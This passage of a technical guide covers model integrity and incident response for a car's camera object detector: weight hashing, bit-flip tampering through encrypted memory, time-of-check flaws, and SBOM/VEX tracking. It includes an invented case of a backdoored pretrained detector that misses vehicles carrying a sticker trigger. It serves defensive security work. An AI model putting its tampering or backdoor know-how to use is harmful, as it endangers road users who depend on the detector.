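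At 30 frames per second, the camera has 33 milliseconds per frame, and hashing the whole detector alone takes 50, so the vehicle can't check it before every image. A check can run in the background, but it detects a change only when it reaches the altered part of the file. If each pass takes five seconds, detection takes 2.5 seconds on average and at most five, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 69 metres.

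#### Results from data-centre hardware

Graphics processors (GPUs) can hash many blocks of data at once. *Sentry* uses this to check models already in GPU memory, in blocks of 8,192 bytes. Its largest test model, the language model GPT2-XL with 1.6 billion weights, took up to 26 seconds to hash on a 64-core workstation processor. The GPU was up to 269 times as fast.

That figure is for the hash function SHA3. With SHA-256, which is more common for signing models, the same GPU was between 1.1 and 30 times as fast as the processor, because modern processors have special instructions for SHA-256. Copying GPT2-XL into one continuous block before hashing required another 8.6 GB of memory, whereas hashing it in place required only 54 MB. An ECU with little spare memory would need to hash the model in place.

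*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, from Intel Labs, reports that a GPU cuts the time needed to check a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds. Neither paper tested a vehicle computer. *Sentry* used workstation and data-centre GPUs, which have far more memory bandwidth than most chips in cars. A faster check would save the detector at most 0.05 seconds. It might be worthwhile for the voice assistant if the car's GPU is not needed for more urgent work at start-up.

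### Changes between the check and the use

Another reason the Intel researchers hashed on the GPU is that the main processor normally checks the model before sending it there, and an attacker can change it in between. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

If the camera's software hashes the detector file in storage and then opens the file again to load it, an attacker can swap the file between the two steps and get an unchecked model into the accelerator. This flaw is easy to introduce by accident. The sample PyTorch code in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* has it, because the code reads the file once to hash it and again to load it. The camera should read the file once into memory that other programs can't write to, then hash and run that copy.

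The weights can still change after that. Another program might exploit a flaw in the accelerator driver, a malicious device might write directly to memory, or a random hardware error might flip a bit. The file in storage stays the same in all these cases, so hashing it again won't detect the change.

#### Encryption doesn't prevent changes

Many vehicle and mobile chips share one memory between the main processor and the accelerator, which can expose a model's weights. In *TESSERA*, Naskar (2026) copied the weights of three models byte for byte from the memory of an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier, a computer for robots and other machines, using administrator rights and no software exploit.

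His proposed design, Tessera, keeps the weights encrypted in shared memory and decrypts them only inside the chip, on their way to the accelerator. This hides them from a thief. It doesn't stop an attacker from changing them, because the encryption combines each bit of the weights *M* with a bit of a secret stream *K* by exclusive or (⊕), which gives 1 if the two bits differ:

*C* = *M* ⊕ *K*

If an attacker flips some bits Δ of the encrypted data, the chip decrypts

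(*C* ⊕ Δ) ⊕ *K* = *M* ⊕ Δ

An attacker can flip bits in the model's weights without the signing key and without triggering an alarm. For example, a quantized weight of 24 is 00011000 in binary. Flipping the first bit gives 10011000, which the chip reads as −104. With a scale of 0.01, the weight changes from 0.24 to −1.04.

Naskar warns that a few such flips can reduce a model's accuracy or cause a misclassification that an attacker has chosen, and calls closing this gap the highest priority before production. He suggests adding an authentication code, a short value computed with a secret key, to every 64 bytes of weights. A hash tree would protect the codes, and its root would stay in a secure part of the chip. If a code didn't match, the chip would stop the transfer before the altered weights reached the accelerator.

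At 16 bytes each, the codes would add about 6 MB to the 25 MB detector, and the tree would take additional space. The codes would also slow down memory access, but nobody has yet measured by how much for this design. Naskar projects that decryption alone would preserve 98.4% of the memory bandwidth, but he calculated this for a chip that doesn't exist yet.

#### Detect a changed model from its power use

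A carmaker without access to the weights could also check the model by measuring the chip's power use, which changes slightly when a weight is altered. Paul and Zuzak (2025), in *Michscan*, recorded the power that a small microcontroller used while it ran four simple neural networks, and compared each recording with a reference from the unaltered model. Their method detected every altered model after five runs, with no false alarms in 1,600 test cases.

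The microcontroller ran only one program, and the researchers needed special measuring equipment. A camera unit also processes images, sends messages and heats up in the sun, all of which affect its power use. The method would need new tests on such a unit before a supplier could rely on it, but it can detect changes in memory that a file hash misses.

### A test on a small research vehicle

In *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026) tested repeated checks during driving on a QCar, a small self-driving research vehicle with cameras and an NVIDIA Jetson Orin computer. The QCar detects objects with YOLOv8, the same general kind of detector as in the camera example.

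The vehicle's computer regularly computed SHA-256 hashes of the YOLOv8 weights and settings and compared them with trusted values stored in a protected location. If a hash didn't match, the computer switched to a backup perception module and restored the original files, without making an emergency stop.

| Test condition | Value |
|---|---|
| Time between checks | 1, 3 or 5 seconds |
| Speed | 0.5–1.75 m/s (1.8–6.3 km/h) |
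| Attacks per condition | 5 |
| Attacks detected | All |
| Detection time in one reported run | 0.030 seconds |
| Time to restore the files in that run | 0.002 seconds |

In a separate run at about 0.33 m/s, the researchers tampered with the software after 10 seconds. The vehicle continued with the backup module and stopped correctly at a stop sign 10 seconds later.

The perfect detection rate isn't surprising for a hash check. The detection time of 0.030 seconds is harder to interpret, because with checks every one to five seconds, detecting a change made at a random moment should take 0.5 to 2.5 seconds on average. A check probably happened to be due just after the attack, so a carmaker shouldn't plan with that number.

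More usefully, the vehicle could change perception modules while moving and still obey a stop sign, though at walking pace it had much more time to react than a car on a motorway. The reported tests covered attacks that changed files, but not attacks that alter the weights only in memory or disable the checking program. Tsai and colleagues note that constantly hashing all the software in a full-size vehicle may be impractical, so they suggest checking only safety-critical files, at staggered times or after events such as an update or a restart.

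### What the car should do when a check fails

When a model's hash is wrong, the right response depends on whether the car is moving and who is driving. A server can refuse to run the model, but a moving car that does so may lose its pedestrian detection in the middle of a junction.

| Situation | Response | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Parked, backup copy passes the check | Load the backup and download a new copy | The car may use an older detector for a while |
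| Parked, no copy passes | Turn off the functions that need the camera, warn the driver and allow manual driving | No emergency braking for pedestrians |
| Moving, driver supervising | Switch to a backup that is already in memory; if there is none, warn the driver and end the function | The driver loses assistance at short notice |
| Moving, car driving itself | Switch to the backup and ask the driver to take over; slow down and stop if nobody responds | The backup has to drive safely in the meantime |

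A parked car should still start if its camera model fails verification, because the driver can operate the car without the camera and may need to leave a dangerous place. Blocking the start would also let an attacker who could change one byte in every camera immobilise 400,000 cars. For a car without a steering wheel, refusing to start a journey is the better choice.

In a moving car, sudden braking can cause a crash even when the alarm is genuine. A car driving itself at 130 km/h travels about 360 metres if the driver needs ten seconds to take over. The backup model therefore has to be in memory and checked before the journey starts. It should also come from a different parent model if possible, to make a shared backdoor less likely. In every case, the camera should report the failure to the carmaker. Uptane's ECU reports already include a field for detected attacks.

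#### False alarms

A hash can fail to match without an attack. The storage may be wearing out, an update may have stopped halfway, or the carmaker may have sent the wrong reference hash. Such errors are rare for any one car but add up across a fleet.

If one check in a million fails by accident, checking the detector each time a car starts, twice a day across the 400,000 cars, produces about 290 false alarms a year. If each car also drives for an hour a day and checks the detector every five seconds, the fleet makes another 288 million checks and gets 288 more false alarms every day. More frequent checks detect tampering sooner but also interrupt a working function more often.

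Hashing the file a second time before reacting takes another 0.05 seconds and eliminates most errors in reading it. A backup copy helps if the storage is damaged. Neither helps if the carmaker sends the wrong reference hash, because every updated car then rejects a good detector. The carmaker can limit the effect of such a mistake by updating a few hundred cars first, and by keeping the old detector and its hash in the car until the new one has passed a check at start-up.

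Methods that look for unusual behaviour raise many more false alarms than hash checks do. Tsai and colleagues also built a detector for laser attacks on the QCar's depth camera. At its best setting it missed no attacks, but it flagged 155 of 3,893 normal samples, or about 4%. At one sample per second, that would be about 143 false alarms per hour. A carmaker could use such an alarm to trigger an immediate hash check of the model, but shouldn't let it turn off the camera by itself.

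## Respond when a component is found to be vulnerable or malicious

The checks in the car confirm that the car runs the detector the carmaker signed, so they still pass if somebody later discovers that a signed component was vulnerable or malicious all along. The carmaker then has to find the affected cars, limit the danger and replace the component.

### Match a warning to a product

Public warnings about software usually have a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number and list the affected product and versions. If the product is a library, the carmaker searches its bills of materials for that name and those versions. This search can fail because inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to connect flaws to products, as Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat told a CVE Program (2026) forum in July. She recommended that SBOMs include package URLs, which are short strings such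 as `pkg:pypi/django@1.11.1` that give a package's type, name and version.

A product can contain a vulnerable library without being vulnerable itself. A VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement tells customers, in machine-readable form, whether a product is affected. CISA's *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023) allows four statuses:

| Status | Meaning | What the author must add |
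|---|---|---|
| Not affected | No action needed | A standard justification or a written explanation |
| Affected | The author recommends action | A statement of what to do |
| Fixed | This version contains the fix | Nothing |
| Under investigation | No final answer yet | Nothing, but the status should change later |

A supplier can use a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement to report that a vulnerability doesn't affect its product. The five standard justifications are that the component is absent, the vulnerable code is absent, the vulnerable code never runs, an attacker can't control it, or a built-in protection blocks the attack. If a product has no VEX statement, the customer can't assume it is safe. Auto-ISAC describes VEX as a promising future extension of SBOMs, so a carmaker that wants these statements now should ask for them in its contracts.

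### Why matching works poorly for weights

Package URL's *PURL TYPES* identifies a Hugging Face model by its owner, name and commit. The camera's parent model might be `pkg:huggingface/example-publisher/road-detector@9f3c1e7`, with the commit written out in full. This identifies a whole repository, which may hold the same model in several file formats, so the record also needs the hash of the file the supplier used. Both identifiers can stop matching:

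| What happens to the model | Package URL still matches | File hash still matches | What connects it to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody uploads a copy under another name | No | Yes | The hash |
| The supplier converts it to safetensors | Only in the intake record | No | An intake record with both hashes |
| The supplier fine-tunes it | No | No | A recorded parent, or a lineage test |
| Somebody merges it with another model | No | No | A record of every parent |

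Merging combines the weights of several models, for example 60% of one and 40% of another. *modelDNA* can recover the proportions by sampling weights at the same positions in every model and finding the mixture that best fits the merged model. For one merged language model, its estimates were within 0.011 of the published proportions. The method needs samples from the candidate parent models, so an investigator must already suspect the right ones.

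Public records often don't name the parent model from which a model was derived. *modelDNA* cites a measurement that over 60% of Hugging Face models document no parent. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) extracted model names from the descriptions of derived models and found the right parent in 54.3% of 2,055 test cases. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes a method that measures the probability a language model assigns to certain texts, without inspecting the weights. It matched models to their parents with 0.74 accuracy when the researchers had the fine-tuning examples. A carmaker shouldn't have to rely on such methods in an emergency, because its supplier can record the parent at the start.

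A flagged model can have many descendants. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* found 419 declared descendants of models that a security database had flagged. One flagged repository, for the object detector YOLO11, had 100 direct descendants. The database had also flagged 43 of the 419, but the lack of a flag on the others is weak evidence that they are safe. For example, most of the 24 descendants of one flagged text classifier had never been scanned.

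### Does CVE cover flaws in weights?

CVE covers flaws in the software around a model much better than flaws in the weights. In October 2025, a working group presented the CVE Board (2025) with a draft playbook on when flaws in AI products should get an identifier. The group stressed that most problems arise in applications rather than models. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the same argument but allows one possible exception, for deliberately backdoored weights. Even then, NVIDIA often prefers supply-chain integrity checks. Those checks don't help once a correctly signed model turns out to be vulnerable or malicious, because its users still need a shared identifier for the problem.

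*FLARE-AI* (2026) notes that it is difficult to give models CVE numbers because a model has no distinct exploited and unexploited states. A detector that misses 2 in 100 vehicles is imperfect, and one that misses 58 in 100 vehicles with a sticker on them probably has a backdoor, but there is no agreed threshold between the two.

Other schemes don't fill the gap:

- The AI Vulnerability Database gives each flaw its own identifier, but *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted only 40 public vulnerability entries, all from 2022 and 2023.
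- Protect AI's Insights DB, the source for *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, had flagged 16,977 models by January 2026. It identifies them by their names on the hub, and its "backdoor" category covers hidden changes to a model's structure rather than behaviour learned in training.
- The EU Vulnerability Database uses CVE identifiers as its basis, according to Cybersecurity Dive, so it probably has the same gap.

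Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used AI to classify about 128,000 CVE entries from 2021 to 2025. About 1.05% concerned ordinary flaws in the AI supply chain, and 0.52% attacks on AI itself. A carmaker that monitors only CVE may therefore never hear about a backdoor in its pretrained model, so it should also follow the publisher's announcements and security research. VEX lets authors create their own vulnerability identifiers and identify products by hash, so the supplier can issue a statement about model weights without waiting for a CVE number.

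### A flaw in the runtime library

The three incidents below are invented. In the first, the chipmaker announces two flaws in versions 3.4.0 and 3.4.1 of the camera's runtime library and fixes both in 3.4.2. One, the loading flaw, lets an attacker take control of the runtime with a malformed model file. The other, the crowd flaw, crashes the runtime if the detector proposes more than 1,000 objects in one image, which could happen if the camera sees a poster covered with tiny pedestrians.

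The carmaker joins the component list to its fleet record:

```sql
SELECT fleet.camera_release, COUNT(DISTINCT fleet.vin) AS cars
FROM fleet
JOIN components ON components.camera_release = fleet.camera_release
WHERE components.name = 'runtime-library'
  AND components.version IN ('3.4.0', '3.4.1')
  AND fleet.last_report >= CURRENT_DATE - 30
GROUP BY fleet.camera_release;
```

The query lists exact versions because a plain text comparison would sort 3.10.0 before 3.4.0. It finds 310,000 cars. Another 78,000 run an older release with version 3.3.9, which doesn't contain the flaws. The remaining 12,000 haven't reported for 30 days, so the carmaker treats them as exposed.

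**Exposure.** The camera checks the carmaker's signature before the runtime opens a model, so an attacker can't use the loading flaw without a signing key. The supplier can declare the camera "not affected" because a built-in protection blocks the attack, but it should record that this status depends on the key staying secret. The camera is "affected" by the crowd flaw, because an attacker needs only a poster to exploit it. A general severity score may not reflect that a software crash turns off pedestrian braking. *Considerations for Vulnerability Management in the Automotive Industry* (Oka and Vadamalu, 2026) discusses SSVC, a decision framework that also covers whether attackers are using a flaw and how the flaw affects public well-being.

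As an immediate measure, the carmaker sends a small signed settings file that limits the detector to its 900 highest-scoring proposals. Before it is sent, the supplier checks that the limit doesn't make the detector miss pedestrians in busy streets. Emergency braking stays on because turning it off in 310,000 cars would probably do more harm than the flaw.

**Fix and closure.** The supplier installs version 3.4.2, repeats the camera's tests and issues a new bill of materials. It doesn't need to retrain the detector. A car counts as fixed when its signed report contains the new library's hash. The VEX status becomes "fixed" for the new release and stays "affected" for the old one.

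The old release may remain in the camera as a backup. CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022) gives an unpatched program kept for rollback as an example of "not affected", because it never runs. But this camera runs its backup if the new files fail a check, so an attacker could bring the flaw back by damaging one file. The carmaker should replace the backup too, once the new release has proved reliable.

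#### How fast is fast enough?

For software in general, Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* cites figures from the security company VulnCheck for the first half of 2026. Among flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, the median time from CVE publication to known exploitation was 80 days, but 23% showed signs of exploitation on or before the day of publication. Quarterly updates would therefore often come too late.

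Published response times for cars vary widely. In 2016, Tesla said it had sent out an over-the-air fix within ten days of a report from Keen Security Lab, a Chinese research team. Fiat Chrysler had known about two researchers' work for almost nine months when *Wired* reported in 2015 that they could control a Jeep remotely. Three days later, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles, whose owners had to install the fix from a USB stick or visit a dealer. The day before the recall, the company had blocked the attack in the mobile network, which protected cars before their owners did anything. Ten days is a reasonable target for the runtime fix, but these cases involved ordinary software. There seems to be no published response time for replacing a backdoored driving model.

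### A backdoor in the pretrained detector

Suppose a researcher reports that the model at commit 9f3c1e7 fails to detect any vehicle with a certain pattern of stickers on its tailgate. The report has no CVE number, so the supplier assigns its own identifier and links it to the downloaded file's hash, a41f….

A search for that hash among the files in the cars finds nothing. The carmaker has to follow the model's descendants:

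a41f… (downloaded file) → d19e… (converted file) → c66b… (trained model 4.2) → 7be2… (build 7) → software part SW-88410-07 → cars

If one link is missing, the search stops there. Safronov and colleagues note that CycloneDX can attach a CVE to a component but doesn't connect it to training stages or dependent models, so the carmaker's own software has to follow those links. In this case, every earlier detector has the same parent, so all 400,000 cars are potentially exposed.

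Fine-tuning may have weakened the backdoor. Testers now know the trigger, so they check by photographing 100 vehicles with and without the stickers. The deployed detector misses 58 vehicles with stickers and two without, so the status changes from "under investigation" to "affected". Even if it had found all 100 stickered vehicles, its true miss rate could still have been almost 3%, because a detector with a 3% miss rate has about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of finding them all. The VEX justifications are poorly suited to model weights. "Component not present" would be literally true, because the downloaded file isn't in the car, but it would mislead customers about the behaviour the detector inherited.

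The carmaker immediately suspends any function that drives without supervision. It leaves emergency braking on, because the detector still finds ordinary vehicles and the radar can trigger braking for many that the detector misses. It also asks the researcher not to publish the pattern yet, since anyone could print it. Delaying publication requires coordination with the other companies that use the model, and *FLARE-AI* describes such coordination as particularly difficult when a flaw affects many AI systems at once.

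**Fix.** The supplier could add stickered vehicles with correct labels to its training data. That might weaken this trigger within weeks, but the publisher may have planted others. A lasting fix needs a different parent model and most of the original work:

| Step | Why it is necessary | Illustrative time |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and vet a new parent | The old weights may contain other triggers | 2 weeks |
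| Fine-tune, quantize and compile | The new parent has different weights | 4 weeks |
| Repeat the safety validation | The new detector makes different mistakes, so the old results don't apply | 10 weeks |
| Assess the type approval | The authority may have to extend it if approved braking behaviour changes | 0–8 weeks |
| Release in stages | A new fault should reach only a few cars | 4 weeks |

That adds up to 20–28 weeks. Going back to an older detector wouldn't help, since they all descend from the same model.

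The carmaker can close the incident when no detector in the fleet, including the backups, descends from a41f… and the new detector passes the sticker test. The supplier also blocks the file in its registry so the next project doesn't use it.

### A stolen signing key

In the third incident, an intruder copies both of the carmaker's private model-signing keys from a backup made outside the hardware security module. The hash-based key for the start-up software is safe.

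An ordinary bill of materials lists software but not necessarily the keys a camera trusts. CycloneDX can record keys as components, and a carmaker that has done so can query the records and learn at once that all 400,000 cars accept the stolen key pair. A second query compares the hashes in the cars' reports with the list of released models. An unknown hash is a strong warning of an attack, but finding none doesn't rule one out, because a compromised camera might send a false report.

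The thief can sign a malicious detector but still has to get it into a car. The update repositories use different keys, so installing it would take physical access or another flaw. The supplier must also change the loading flaw's status from "not affected" to "affected" for cars still running version 3.4.1, because a malformed model signed by the thief would now pass the signature check.

The carmaker immediately stops releasing models until it has checked its signing and update systems. The detectors already in the cars are still genuine, so the carmaker leaves them on.

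Cars can't rely on looking up revoked keys online, so the carmaker replaces the keys by sending new start-up software that contains the new public keys and leaves out the old ones. The same update must include new signatures for the camera's installed detector. If the camera removed the old keys before receiving these signatures, it would reject the detector at the next start.

Suppose 95% of cars connect within a week and another 4% within three months. The last 1%, or 4,000 cars, trust the stolen keys for longer. The carmaker can write to their owners and have dealers install the update at the next service. It could also have designed the cars to suspend unsupervised driving after 90 days without contact, while keeping emergency braking. When one of these cars reconnects, it should replace the keys before it accepts any model.

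#### Block old versions without losing the way back

After fixing an ordinary flaw, the carmaker wants cars to reject the old release, but it may need that release if the new one has a fault. It can wait two weeks before raising the minimum version that cars will install, accepting that an attacker could also reinstall the old release during that time.

Waiting is more dangerous when a signing key has been stolen. The thief can put any version number or date on a malicious model, so neither a minimum version nor a rule to accept only signatures from before the theft will block it. Removing the old keys blocks the model but also invalidates the backup detector's signatures. The carmaker should therefore re-sign the last good detector with the new keys and a higher release number, and send it with the key update, so that it has a trusted version to return to.

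Before closing the incident, the carmaker confirms that test cameras reject a model signed with the old keys and accept the newly signed backup. It then tracks how many cars haven't reported having the new start-up software, and keeps the incident open for those cars.

### Records to prepare and a drill

Each query depends on records that the carmaker can't easily create after the warning arrives:

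| Incident | Records it needs beforehand |
|---|---|
| Runtime flaw | Every library and version in each camera release; the release last confirmed in each car |
| Backdoored parent | Original and converted hashes; every parent of every model; links from trained models to deployed models and part numbers |
| Stolen key | The keys each release trusts; everything each key has signed; the hashes of all released models |
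| All three | The contents of each car's backup; the date of its last report; contacts at the supplier, chipmaker and authorities |

A drill shows whether these records work together. An independent team chooses a pretrained model, gives the responders only a renamed copy, and prepares a list of the cars that contain models derived from it. Within four hours, the responders must sort all 400,000 cars into affected, unaffected and unknown. They pass if they find at least 99% of the affected cars and leave no more than 2% of the fleet unknown. If the 12,000 silent cars counted as unknown, they would make up 3% of the fleet, and the carmaker would fail until it had better contact with them.

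The team can test the stolen-key response on 20 test cars, two of which stay disconnected for the first two days. Within 72 hours, all 20 must reject a model signed with the old key and be able to return to the last good detector.
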